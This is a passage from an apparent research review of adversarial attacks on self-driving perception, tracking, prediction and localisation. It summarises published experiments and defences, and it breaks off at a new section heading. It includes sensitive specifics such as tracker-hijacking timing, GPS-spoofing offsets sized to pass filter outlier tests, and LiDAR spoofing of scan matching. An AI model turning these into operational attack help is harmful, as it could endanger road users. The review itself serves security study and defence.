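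The main difficulty was the grid that LiDAR networks use to summarise points. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny change in shape usually has no effect on the summary and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. The researchers replaced this yes-or-no value with a steep but smooth curve during optimisation. This step appears to have been essential, since the full method hid the cone in 100% of scenes, compared with 9% for a search method that didn't use the curve and 8% for random dents of similar size.

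The attacker had white-box knowledge of both networks. For each type of object, the researchers used 100 real driving scenes from KITTI, a public dataset, in which the systems always detected the normal object. They placed the altered version 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h, and counted a success only if both detectors missed it. The attack succeeded in every scene with the cone and a bench, and in 91–97% of scenes with a toy car, depending on the pair of networks. Objects designed for one pair of networks also worked against another pair about 75% of the time.

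The physical evidence comes in two parts:

- **Full size, LiDAR only:** The researchers drove a car with a LiDAR around a 3D-printed cube. Apollo's detector found the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 frames for an ordinary box of the same size.
- **Miniature, both sensors:** They placed a small printed cone on a model road in front of a real camera and a real LiDAR. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions with the pair of networks it was designed for, and at 17 of 20 with another pair. With the second pair, though, even the normal cone went undetected at four positions.

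In a closed-loop simulation at 30 km/h, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped before the normal cone in all 100. According to the log, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame. Tracking could not make up for the missed detections because it never received one to start a track from.

This is the section's strongest evidence that an attack can pass through fusion and change how a vehicle drives, but it covers only rule-based late fusion. Cao, Wang and colleagues did not test networks that learn to combine the sensors. They also did not test a full-size object with a real camera and a real LiDAR together.

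Ordinary defences left the attack's success rate high. Smoothing the inputs lowered it to 66% without harming detection of normal objects, and retraining one camera network on altered examples lowered it to 69%. The researchers suggested adding sensors with different viewpoints, or radar. According to Khan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that objects can interfere with cameras, LiDAR and radar at the same time, so adding radar doesn't remove the problem.

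Recent work also reduces how much the attacker needs to know. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes adversarial objects designed using only the confidence scores of two kinds of detector, one using a single camera and the other combining a camera with LiDAR. It reports that the objects also worked against other perception systems and from different viewpoints. The paper calls the attack black-box, but it would be grey-box in the scheme of Shen and colleagues because it requires access to confidence scores. A roadside attacker would not normally see these scores, but someone with a similar vehicle or a copy of its software might.

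### Coordinated light and laser signals

An attacker could also send each sensor a separate false signal. Khan and colleagues propose projecting an infrared pattern that a camera records as a pedestrian, while a second device adds matching points to the LiDAR data. They target an early-fusion system, in which the two false signals would support each other.

The grey-box attacker knows roughly where the camera and LiDAR sit relative to each other, and could not make the two phantoms coincide without this knowledge. The signals must also match in time to within tens of milliseconds, because a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of a pedestrian.

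Khan and colleagues simulated the attack in data instead of building the equipment. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a KITTI image and added artificial points at the corresponding place in the point cloud. The detector reported the phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

The result is a weak test of fusion because it shows one representative scene and gives no success rate. Khan and colleagues describe the detector as a fusion model based on PointPillars, but standard PointPillars uses only LiDAR points, and their background section lists it among the LiDAR detectors. If the tested version also used only LiDAR points, the false points alone produced the phantom. Repeating the test with only the false points or only the picture would show whether coordinating them mattered.

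The simulation also assumes that the attacker can produce both signals. Car cameras filter out most infrared light, bright light can saturate the image instead of forming a recognisable shape, and air and sunlight weaken the pattern over distance. Khan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim only that fusion would be vulnerable if an attacker overcame them.

### Sensors that are out of step

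Fusion also assumes that the image and the point cloud show the same moment. If a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car 10 metres ahead, a point cloud that is one second old shows the car 20 metres away. Unless the software corrects for the vehicle's own movement, the data from the two sensors no longer line up, and the sensors seem to contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR by one second in recorded nuScenes data and tested BEVFusion, a network that projects camera and LiDAR features onto a shared map seen from above. Some of the boxes it predicted from the combined data moved away from the true positions, and it missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. An attacker wouldn't have to choose which object to hide or control where a false box appeared, so delaying the data takes much less precision than spoofing.

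The experiment illustrates a possible attack but doesn't establish how often it would work. The researchers showed one case, inserted the delay directly, and noted that BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to late LiDAR data. Earlier research on misaligned sensors mostly considered delays below half a second, whereas attacks that slow detectors have caused delays of more than eight seconds in some cases. Software that compares timestamps could reject such an old point cloud, but the vehicle would then have to rely on the camera alone.

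### Benchmarks, guarantees and a choice between sensors

Benchmarks from 2026 confirm that adding a sensor isn't enough to stop the error. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, 2026) tested five systems that combine cameras with radar. Moderate disturbances of the camera image severely degraded both object detection and depth estimation, even though the radar was available. The study doesn't cover LiDAR, but the same problem may well arise there, because a network that has learned to rely on one sensor inherits that sensor's errors. Khan and colleagues list a 2024 attack by Cheng and colleagues that misled camera–LiDAR fusion by altering only the camera's input.

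*ATLAS* compares nine detectors under simulated LiDAR attacks. Those that did better on ordinary benchmarks tended to resist the removal of points better, but they more readily mistook injected phantoms for real objects. The researchers trace the weakness to phantoms to a common training method that copies objects from a library into other scenes. A detector trained this way learns to recognise a car from its points even when the surroundings don't fit. Only one of the nine detectors combines LiDAR with a camera, so the comparison can't show whether fusion in general avoids this trade-off.

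Certified methods aim for a guarantee instead of a success rate. For an input *x* and a network *f*, a certificate typically states that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every disturbance *δ* of size at most *ε*.

In 2021, Cao, Wang and colleagues considered certified defenses unsuitable against their attack because the guarantees covered small digital changes to images, not physical changes in three dimensions. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have since applied certification to systems with several sensors, but they stress that fusion alone doesn't provide a guarantee. Each guarantee also covers only changes up to a set size, *ε*. A guarantee for slight shifts of LiDAR points, for example, doesn't apply when a laser removes nearly all of a car's points.

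Fusion can block an attack but can also be attacked itself, and how much it protects depends on what the attacker wants to falsify. A camera and a LiDAR can each detect whether an object is present and in which direction, so an attacker has to fool both to create a phantom on an empty road, which is much harder. When a LiDAR is paired with a single camera, only the LiDAR measures distance directly, so fusion offers far less protection against an attack that makes a real car appear in the wrong place. A system that doesn't combine the sensors for detection, such as Autoware's default configuration for detecting vehicles, lacks this protection altogether.

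Zhou recommends that fusion systems estimate each sensor's reliability, check the sensors against each other, and keep operating safely if one badly degrades. But an attacker who can make the LiDAR look unreliable could make the vehicle rely on the camera alone, and an ordinary printed patch might then be enough to cause an error.

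## Do tracking and prediction filter errors or enlarge them?

Tracking and prediction filter some errors and enlarge others. A tracker keeps a record of each object from frame to frame, so it can filter out most brief detection failures. But that record can also preserve a false position or speed, which prediction then projects several seconds ahead.

### How a tracker remembers an object

Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, describe what a common family of camera trackers stores for each object:

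**x** = (*u*, *v*, *s*, *r*, *u̇*, *v̇*, *ṡ*).

Here *u* and *v* are the centre of the object's box, *s* is its size and *r* its aspect ratio. The dotted symbols are rates of change. For each new frame, the tracker goes through much the same steps as Autoware's:

1. **Predict:** A Kalman filter moves every track forward to the time of the new frame, usually assuming constant velocity.
2. **Match:** The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones, mostly by their overlap (IoU). Some trackers also compare appearance. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.
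3. **Update:** The filter moves each matched track part of the way from its predicted position to the detected one and adjusts its velocity. The size of this correction depends on how noisy the designers expect the detections to be.
4. **Create or delete:** An unmatched detection becomes a track only after *H* consecutive frames. The tracker deletes a track after *R* consecutive frames without a match.

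*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to set *R* to two seconds and *H* to 0.2 seconds, or 60 and six frames at 30 frames per second.

After a brief detection failure, the next detection usually matches the track again and resets the count of misses to zero. This is one reason hiding a stop sign from a detector may not change how a vehicle drives.

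A surviving track may still be inaccurate. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the detector misses it for two seconds, a tracker that assumes constant velocity will place that car 12 metres too far ahead. The planner still receives an object, but the vehicle behind may brake too late.

### Sixty misses in a row

If an attack hides an object in a share *p* of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the object in all 60 frames of a given window is *p*<sup>60</sup>. Over 120 frames, or four seconds, the chance that it hides the object for at least 60 frames in a row rises to *p*<sup>60</sup>(1 + 60(1 − *p*)).

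| Success rate per frame | All 60 frames of a given window | At least one such run in 120 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 18% |
| 98% | 30% | 65% |
| 99% | 55% | 88% |

Jia and colleagues therefore argue that even a 98% success rate may not be enough. An attack that fails in one of every 60 frames succeeds in 98.3% of them, but that one detection can stop the tracker from deleting the object's track. They knew of no attack that came close to 98%, and *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is still the case.

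However, real frames are not independent. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves less than half a metre between frames, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose the patch works in 90% of frames on average, but each success has a 99% chance of being followed by another. The chance that it works in all 60 frames of a given window is then about 50%, compared with 0.2% if the frames were independent.

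Correlation can also help the vehicle. If a patch always fails at a certain distance, the car may reach that distance before there have been 60 misses in a row. The longest run of misses is therefore more informative than the average success rate.

The tracker's settings matter just as much. According to Jia and colleagues, real systems often set *R* and *H* below the recommended values. If a tracker deletes a track after five misses, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames has a 59% chance of deleting it in a given five-frame window, even if success in each frame is independent of the others.

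### Capturing a track instead of deleting it

Jia and colleagues exploit the tracker's memory with an attack they call tracker hijacking. It removes the object's real box from the detector's output and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the predicted one enough for the tracker to match them. The tracker then records the shift as movement.

At 30 frames per second, an attack that shifts an object's detected box sideways by half a metre between consecutive frames makes the object appear to move at 15 metres per second. If the filter adds only a tenth of that speed to the track's velocity, the track starts drifting sideways at 1.5 metres per second. When the attack stops, the object's real box may no longer overlap the predicted one. The track then continues without a match for up to two seconds and drifts up to 3 metres, almost the width of a lane. Meanwhile,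 the real object needs six detections before it gets a new track.

An attacker could use this to make a parked car seem to cut in, or to make the car ahead seem to leave the lane. After a single capture, the false car could remain for two seconds, but the real car would lack its own track for only 0.2 seconds. A brief capture is therefore better suited to causing unnecessary braking than to hiding a car until a collision.

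The researchers tested 20 video clips selected from a random sample of 100. The attack needed two to three frames on average, and with three frames it succeeded nearly every time. Attacks that only removed the box succeeded in at most about 25% of cases unless they lasted long enough to delete the track. Capturing a parked car was easier, because the false movement differed more from the car's apparent motion.

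These results are for altered video, and success meant only that the real object no longer matched an existing track. Later work found the original method weak but confirmed the mechanism. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a printed patch that captured tracks about four times as often as the earlier method on recorded data. The patch succeeded in 77.5% of tests with a real vehicle. In separate simulations with Baidu Apollo, the attack caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of cases on average. The attacker had to know the detector's internals but not the tracker's.

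### Phantoms and learned memory

With the recommended settings, a tracker filters out missed objects much better than false ones. An error that appears in 80% of frames has a 26% chance of appearing in six given frames in a row, which is enough to create a phantom track. Deleting a real track takes 60 frames in a row, and the chance of the error appearing in all of them is about one in 650,000.

Wu and colleagues tested longer-lasting false detections by altering 300 consecutive frames on each of seven simulated maps, using two detectors with four trackers. With the weaker detector, an overall tracking score fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. Another score, which subtracts all errors from 100%, fell as low as −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object. In the first frames, however, false detections were still rare and tracking was largely unaffected.

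The attack altered the whole camera image digitally, so the experiment provides little evidence of what an attacker could do on a road. A version that used one fixed disturbance for every frame also produced many false detections of birds or chairs, depending on the detector. A driving system that tracks mainly vehicles would often discard these.

Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter and matching rules with a network that carries a learned description of each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that carrying descriptions forward smooths out errors in single frames but also passes a corrupted description on to later frames. These trackers can follow only a fixed number of objects, so phantom objects that persist can displace real ones.

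Bouzidi and colleagues tested attacks on two tracking benchmarks, lowering the overall tracking score by up to 30 points and increasing identity switches more than tenfold. They argue that conventional trackers, which match objects anew in each frame, contain such errors better. But this protection is limited because a captured track in these trackers also keeps its false velocity after the attack ends.

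### Losing an object's history

An attacker can disrupt tracking by changing an object's class label, even when every bounding box is in the right place. Baidu Apollo and Autoware both consider an object's class when matching it to a track, so a wrong label can break the match. Zhang and colleagues tested this on recorded nuScenes data by switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and, after half a second, deleted the car's original track along with its history. The new track was too short for the prediction network to use, so the car had no forecast.

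This requires less precision and continuity than hiding the car completely. But the researchers inserted the wrong labels directly and showed only one case, and they note that the outcome depends on the tracker and predictor. The vehicle still detected an object in the car's position, so a planner could react to where the car was but not to where it was going.

Wang and colleagues disrupted tracking without causing any detection error. Their attacker is a pedestrian or vehicle that moves close to another pedestrian or vehicle and then suddenly changes speed. The tracker's prediction for the attacker now lies closer to the other object, so the tracker assigns the attacker's identity and history to that object. A pedestrian walking alongside the road could then be assigned the history of one walking towards the road, and the autonomous vehicle might stop unnecessarily.

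In simulation, the attack transferred the identity every time against a simple tracker that the attacker had full knowledge of, and up to 93% of the time against five others. Simplified movements that a person could perform succeeded in up to 45% of real-world trials. Protecting the detector would not help against this attack because the detector is already working correctly.

### How a small shift becomes a large forecast error

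None of the papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed covered attacks on prediction. Research since then shows that forecasts can enlarge small position errors considerably. In the simplest case, a predictor extends the line through an object's last two positions. If these are Δ*t* seconds apart and the latest is wrong by *e* metres, the forecast for *T* seconds ahead is wrong by

*e*(1 + *T*/Δ*t*).

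With positions half a second apart, an error of 0.2 metres grows to 1.4 metres in a three-second forecast. Fitting a straight line to the last six positions would reduce the forecast error to about 0.28 metres, but would respond more slowly when a car really changed direction.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested neural predictors by slightly altering a nearby car's recorded path. They moved each position by at most 1 metre and kept speed and acceleration within normal limits. Across three predictors and three datasets, the average forecast error rose by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast was off by an average of more than 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane, which the researchers considered enough to affect driving decisions.

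In one case, a car that was driving straight ahead seemed to be changing lanes. Apollo's planning rules would have responded by braking at 12 metres per second squared. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Apollo in a simulator. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a more realistic model of how cars move and still increased forecast errors by more than 50%. Some of its attacks made the simulated vehicle leave the road or hit another car.

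The attacker in these experiments misleads the predictor by driving in a certain way. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead started with a sensor error. They placed ordinary objects around a parked car to change the bounding box detected from LiDAR data. The box typically moved by no more than a metre, but its heading sometimes reversed. The predictor then forecast that the parked car would drive into the autonomous vehicle's path.

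In one predictor, an error in the most recent frame changed the forecast most. Without an attack, the forecast averaged 6.3 metres from the vehicle's planned path. An error in the oldest of five frames reduced that distance to 5.9 metres, while an error in the newest reduced it to 3.9 metres. An attacker could therefore concentrate on one point along the road instead of attacking throughout the vehicle's approach.

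In 100 recorded scenes, up to 63% of the false forecasts crossed the vehicle's planned path. Lou and colleagues call this a collision rate, but no vehicles collided. They also recorded data while driving a test car past a parked car at 5 or 10 kilometres per hour. They fed the data into the driving software afterwards, so these tests were not closed-loop. The attack changed the planned path by more than 1 metre in 18 of 20 runs, whereas randomly placed objects never did. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

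### Why many forecast errors disappear

A false forecast has to last long enough to affect the vehicle's motion. In one of the datasets used by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 53.6% of attacks on a single forecast caused a deviation of more than half a lane. The share fell to 22% when the attack had to mislead six consecutive forecasts over three seconds. Consecutive forecasts share most of their input, so the attacker can't choose the best positions for each one separately. Khan and colleagues describe short evaluations as a general weakness of research on perception attacks.

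An attacker who misleads a predictor by the way they drive has to continue from wherever that driving puts their car. According to *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), earlier methods ignored this. To fake a manoeuvre, the car may have to swerve so far that it ends up performing a different manoeuvre from the original, which could cancel the attack's practical effect.

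Complete driving systems also contain safeguards that research setups often leave out. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that Apollo smooths an object's path before forecasting and may make no forecast if the object is moving too slowly. It would therefore not forecast movement for the parked car in Lou's experiment. Apollo also uses the vulnerable type of neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere, it bases its forecasts largely on the lanes.

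These safeguards don't stop every attack. A steady shift can still look like movement after smoothing, as in the camouflage attack by Ju and colleagues, which made a vehicle seem to cut in. Errors in the autonomous vehicle's estimate of its own position can also distort forecasts.

The effect of tracking and prediction therefore depends on the type of error:

| Detection error | Effect of tracking | Effect of prediction |
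|---|---|---|
| Object missed for a few frames | Filters the error by continuing the track | Continues the forecast, which becomes less accurate if the object changes speed |
| Object missed for longer than the deletion limit | Passes the error on by deleting the track | Produces no forecast |
| Phantom in a single frame | Filters the error before it becomes a track | None |
| Moving phantom in most frames | Enlarges the error by filling the gaps | Can project the phantom into the vehicle's path |
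| Random shifts in position | Reduces the error by averaging | Can enlarge what remains, especially in the newest frame |
| Steady shift in one direction | Turns the shift into a false velocity | Enlarges the error further into the future |
| Lasting wrong label | Can erase the object's history | May produce no forecast |

### Checking whether a movement is plausible

A driving system can compare an object's apparent movement with what a real vehicle could do. Lou and colleagues used this idea to detect their own attack. In a simple model of a car, the largest possible change of heading between two frames is

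Δ*h*<sub>max</sub> = *v*Δ*t* tan(*θ*<sub>max</sub>)/*L*,

where *v* is the speed, Δ*t* the time between frames, *θ*<sub>max</sub> the maximum steering angle and *L* the distance between the front and rear axles. With the researchers' values for a typical car, an object moving at 2 metres per second could turn by at most 36 degrees in half a second. A sudden reversal of its heading is therefore impossible.

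The check flagged a scene if the heading changed too much in at least two frames, and it caught 44.5% of 400 attacked scenes. Replacing the suspicious values with physically plausible ones reduced the share of forecasts that crossed the vehicle's path from 40% to 25%. Retraining the predictor on attacked examples reduced that share only to 35%. PercepGuard, an existing system that checks whether an object's boxes move as expected for its class, flagged only four of the 400 scenes, which Lou and colleagues attribute to the small size of the shifts.

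Zhang, Hu and colleagues looked for unusually variable acceleration instead. Their detector recognised 88% of the altered paths but flagged 27% of normal ones. If one path in a thousand were an attack, there would be about 300 false alarms for each attack detected. The system only smooths a flagged path, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily cause braking. The smoothing reduced forecast errors under attack by only 12%, and increased errors by 6% when there was no attack.

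Such checks work best against abrupt or erratic changes. A smooth false drift can stay within the limits of how a real car moves. The identity-transfer attack is even harder to catch this way, because the attacker actually makes the movements that the tracker observes.

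## How does an error in the vehicle's own position spread?

If a vehicle's estimate of its own position is wrong, its software can misplace every object on the map, even when the detectors and the tracker work correctly. The vehicle can also steer off an empty road. An attacker can cause such an error through the camera, the LiDAR or the satellite receiver, but usually has to overcome the other sensors used in the estimate.

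### Four sources of position

| Source | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Calculates an absolute position from satellite signals, to within centimetres if ground stations supply corrections | Atmospheric delays, reflected signals, spoofing |
| IMU | Adds up accelerations and rotations since the last known position | Small errors accumulate |
| LiDAR map matching | Finds the position at which the current point cloud best fits a stored map | Rain, fog, outdated maps |
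| Visual SLAM | Follows distinctive points from image to image to estimate the camera's movement and map the surroundings | Poor light, surfaces without texture |

SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) also works with LiDAR. An IMU reacts fastest, but a constant acceleration error of only 0.05 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 2.5 metres after ten seconds, so the other sources have to correct it regularly. According to *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), the IMU in Baidu Apollo updates 200 times a second, LiDAR map matching five times and the satellite receiver once.

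### Why objects, forecasts and steering depend on it

A detector measures where an object is relative to the vehicle. To place the object on the map, the software adds the vehicle's own position:

**p**<sub>map</sub> = **p**<sub>vehicle</sub> + Rot(*θ*) · **p**<sub>relative</sub>,

where Rot(*θ*) rotates the measurement by the vehicle's heading *θ*. A position error of one metre shifts every object by one metre. A heading error has a larger effect on distant objects: one degree moves an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres.

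The measured distance to an object stays correct, so a constant position error need not affect braking for a car straight ahead. But the lanes come from the map, so a shift of one metre can put a car in the wrong lane. A changing error also affects tracking, because trackers often use map coordinates to keep parked cars still while the vehicle moves. If the position error grows, parked cars seem to move. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that localisation errors can spread to object detection, trajectory prediction and planning.

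Steering depends most directly on the position estimate. If the estimate shifts half a metre to the right, the controller steers left until the car appears to be back in the middle of its lane. The car is then actually half a metre too far left. In the highly automated systems that Shen, Won and colleagues describe, perception is used only to detect obstacles, and the system relies on localisation alone to detect that the car is leaving the road.

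### How much weight a false position gets

A Kalman filter first uses the IMU to predict the vehicle's position *x*. When another source supplies a measurement *z*, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), with *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*).

*P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the measurement, both in square metres. The square root of a variance is roughly the typical error, so *P* = 0.01 corresponds to 10 centimetres and *R* = 0.09 to 30 centimetres. With these values, the gain *K* is 0.1, and a 1-metre error in the satellite position moves the estimate by 0.1 metres. If *P* grows to 0.09, the gain rises to 0.5 and the same error moves the estimate by 0.5 metres.

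Many filters also reject measurements that lie too far from the prediction. A common test discards a measurement if

(*z* − *x*)²/(*P* + *R*) > 3.841,

a limit that an honest measurement exceeds only about 5% of the time. An offset of 1 metre fails this test in both examples, so an attacker would do better with the largest offset that passes.

| | Confident filter (*P* = 0.01) | Uncertain filter (*P* = 0.09) |
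|---|---|---|
| Gain *K* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shift from a 1 m offset, without the test | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Largest offset that passes the test | 0.62 m | 0.83 m |
| Shift from that offset | 0.06 m | 0.42 m |

The filter with higher uncertainty accepts a larger offset and gives it more weight, so the attacker can move the position estimate almost seven times as far in one step.

LiDAR positions then move the estimate back toward the true position. Apollo's filter receives five of these between two satellite positions. If each one halves the error, 3% of it remains when the next false satellite position arrives. If each removes a tenth, 59% remains, and the next false position adds to it.

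### Waiting until the other sensors are uncertain

Shen, Won and colleagues studied how far false satellite signals could move Apollo's position estimate, which normally has an error of about 5 centimetres. For each ten-second window of a recorded drive, they searched for the most damaging sequence of false positions. In 76% of the windows, sensor fusion kept even this sequence from shifting the estimate by 0.9 metres, the minimum needed to leave a local road.

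In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. The false satellite positions had moved the estimate so far that the filter began to reject the correct LiDAR positions as outliers. If *P* and the LiDAR's variance are both 0.01, for example, a correct LiDAR position fails the test above once the estimate is more than 28 centimetres off. The satellite receiver is then the only source left to correct the IMU. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

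It happened mainly when the filter or the LiDAR map matching was unusually uncertain. In artificial data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres. An attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty from outside, so the researchers designed an attack with two stages, called FusionRipper:

1. A following vehicle sends satellite signals with a constant false offset and watches the target. Most of the time, the target hardly reacts. If it drifts towards the lane line, the filter is probably uncertain.
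2. The attacker then increases the offset exponentially to trigger the take-over effect before the filter recovers.

The tests used six recorded drives. When the attack had two minutes and used the best settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts shifted the position estimate far enough to send the car off the road, and at least 91.3% shifted it far enough to put the car in the oncoming lane. Successful attempts took about half a minute on average. Both stages were needed for such high success rates. On Apollo's own recording, the complete attack reached the off-road distance in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the constant offset alone and 10% for the growing offset alone.

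A real attacker wouldn't know the best settings in advance. When the researchers chose them using other drives, the average success rates fell to 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane. These figures are more realistic, but they still depend on the attacker being able to practise on vehicles of the same model.

The researchers also calculated how Apollo's steering reaction would change the recorded LiDAR and IMU data. When they accounted for this, the success rates on that recording fell by only one to three percentage points. In a closed-loop simulation of the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. They did not test the attack on a real vehicle.

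The attack's success depends heavily on how precisely the attacker can place the false position. The researchers assumed a typical error of 6 centimetres, and when they tripled it, the success rates fell to 84% and 74%. According to Zhang and colleagues, satellite spoofing is often precise only to within metres. It is not known whether the attack would work with errors that large.

There is also little evidence on other vehicles. Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software the researchers could obtain. They also tried two other Kalman filters, but these had errors of 1 to 2 metres without an attack, and even random false positions usually defeated them. An attacker who also disturbed the LiDAR might not have to wait until the position estimate was uncertain, but the study didn't test this.

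### Attacks through the camera

Some localisation systems use a neural network to convert a camera image directly into a position. *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks* (2022) describes a patch that made such a network place a car too far back along its route. The error reached 33 metres compared with a plain black patch, which controls for the part of the scene that any patch hides. A car that relied on this estimate would drive straight through an intersection where it should turn, because the estimate would show that it had not yet arrived there. But a system that also used an IMU or a satellite receiver could easily detect an error this large.

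Visual SLAM has a different weakness because it calculates the camera's movement on the assumption that most of the scene is stationary. A moving image on a wall or floor can therefore look like movement of the vehicle itself. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) used projected video to cause severe position errors in a widely used visual SLAM program. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked visual SLAM with a barely noticeable printed patch and proposed detecting such patches by looking for abnormal textures in the surroundings.

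### Attacks through the LiDAR

LiDAR localisation relies on scan matching, which searches for the shift and rotation that best align the current point cloud with a map or an earlier scan. How well this works depends on the surroundings. Between two long, smooth walls, for example, the points fix the vehicle's sideways position but give little information about how far along the walls it is. A single building corner may supply most of that information.

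Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, calculate this weakness from the matrix

*H* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *J<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*J<sub>i</sub>*,

where *J<sub>i</sub>* describes how the mismatch at point *i* changes when the estimated position or heading changes slightly. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of *H* is the movement that the scan constrains least. The position is vulnerable if the few points that constrain this movement lie close together, because one laser can then affect them all. In simulations with one scan-matching program, a false wall caused an average error of 0.6 metres in the least vulnerable places and 16.7 metres in the most vulnerable.

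The researchers then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors and measured the effect on three localisation programs. Removing points caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and adding a false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The false wall had been more effective in simulation, but the real equipment could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers.

These figures measure the error in the estimated position, not how far the vehicle strayed. The programs used only LiDAR, and the researchers limited its range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks that might have helped. They suggested adding an IMU as a defence.

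A year later, *D-SLAMSpoof* described an attack that also works among buildings and against software that combines LiDAR with an IMU. Its false wall is shaped to pull the scan matching in a consistent direction and moves back and forth to keep creating new mismatches. Each movement is small enough for the software to accept the points as a match. In a real-world test, this attack disrupted the combined system, while two earlier methods had no effect. The attack still depends on injecting a precise pattern of points, which is much harder with a LiDAR that randomises its pulses.

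### False positions that distort the point cloud

An error can also spread in the opposite direction, from the position estimate to the LiDAR data. A LiDAR on a moving vehicle changes position during each sweep, which distorts the points it records. On a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a sensor that completes 20 sweeps a second moves 1.5 metres during each one. The software uses the vehicle's estimated movement to correct this distortion before the detector receives the points.

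Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) proposed corrupting this correction with false satellite positions in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*. Using recorded nuScenes data, they changed the vehicle's estimated path by at most 10 centimetres at each moment. One detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell by about 75% for easily visible cars. When they also altered the vehicle's estimated rotation, the detector's precision fell almost to zero.

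Zhang and colleagues doubt the attack is feasible because it optimises the false path using the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. Li and colleagues report that a false path can transfer to other sweeps and other detectors, which would make the attacker less dependent on that data. Random position errors of similar size also lowered the precision by 64%, so an attacker might do considerable damage without the LiDAR data.

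A greater obstacle may be how quickly the error must change. An offset that stays constant during a sweep shifts all the points together and barely distorts their shape, so the error has to change within a twentieth of a second. Apollo receives only one satellite position a second, and the IMU supplies the movement in between. Li and colleagues altered the path directly, at 100 points per sweep, and did not show that satellite spoofing could produce such rapid changes.

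### A car that seems to accelerate

An error that grows more slowly can still distort predictions. Suppose the vehicle's position error is 0, 0.1 and 0.3 metres at three moments half a second apart. A parked car seems to move at 0.2 and then 0.4 metres per second, an acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared. A forecast that continues this acceleration for three seconds predicts that the parked car will move about 3 metres, ten times the largest position error.

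In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how such errors spread by running recorded nuScenes data through a chain of detection, tracking and prediction software. They added errors of less than 1 metre to the vehicle's own position before the data reached the detector. In the case they present, the predictor wrongly forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. A planner might brake or swerve in response, but the experiment didn't include one.

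An attacker could in principle cause this error remotely, without placing any object on the road, by spoofing satellite signals or disturbing the IMU. But the researchers chose the error and inserted it directly, so the result only shows how sensitive the predictor was. It doesn't show that an attacker could produce the same error through a working fusion filter. The attack also leaves a clue, because the same position error affects every tracked object. If several parked cars appear to start moving in the same way at once, an error in the vehicle's own position is the more likely cause.

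### Comparing the position with another source

Shen, Won and colleagues suggest checking the position against the lane lines in the camera image, since the lines should move in the image when the car is leaving its lane. In 2020, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras, and Autoware did not use it. Shen (2022), in *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, developed the idea into a defence that also responds to an attack by stopping the vehicle, and tested it in a closed loop on a chassis the size of a real car. The check has to allow for intended lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker can also falsify the lane lines with a patch on the road.

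*D-SLAMSpoof* instead compares the speed and direction from LiDAR localisation with those from inertial sensors, which lasers don't affect. This check detected attacks with over 90% accuracy. The vehicle then relies on inertial sensors alone for its position and restarts LiDAR localisation when the attack ends. Because inertial errors accumulate, this works better against a spoofer that the vehicle soon passes than against one that follows it.

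## How do the planner and the controller turn an error into motion?

An error that survives detection, fusion and tracking must still change the plan, and the new plan must move the vehicle far enough to do damage.

### Direct and indirect errors

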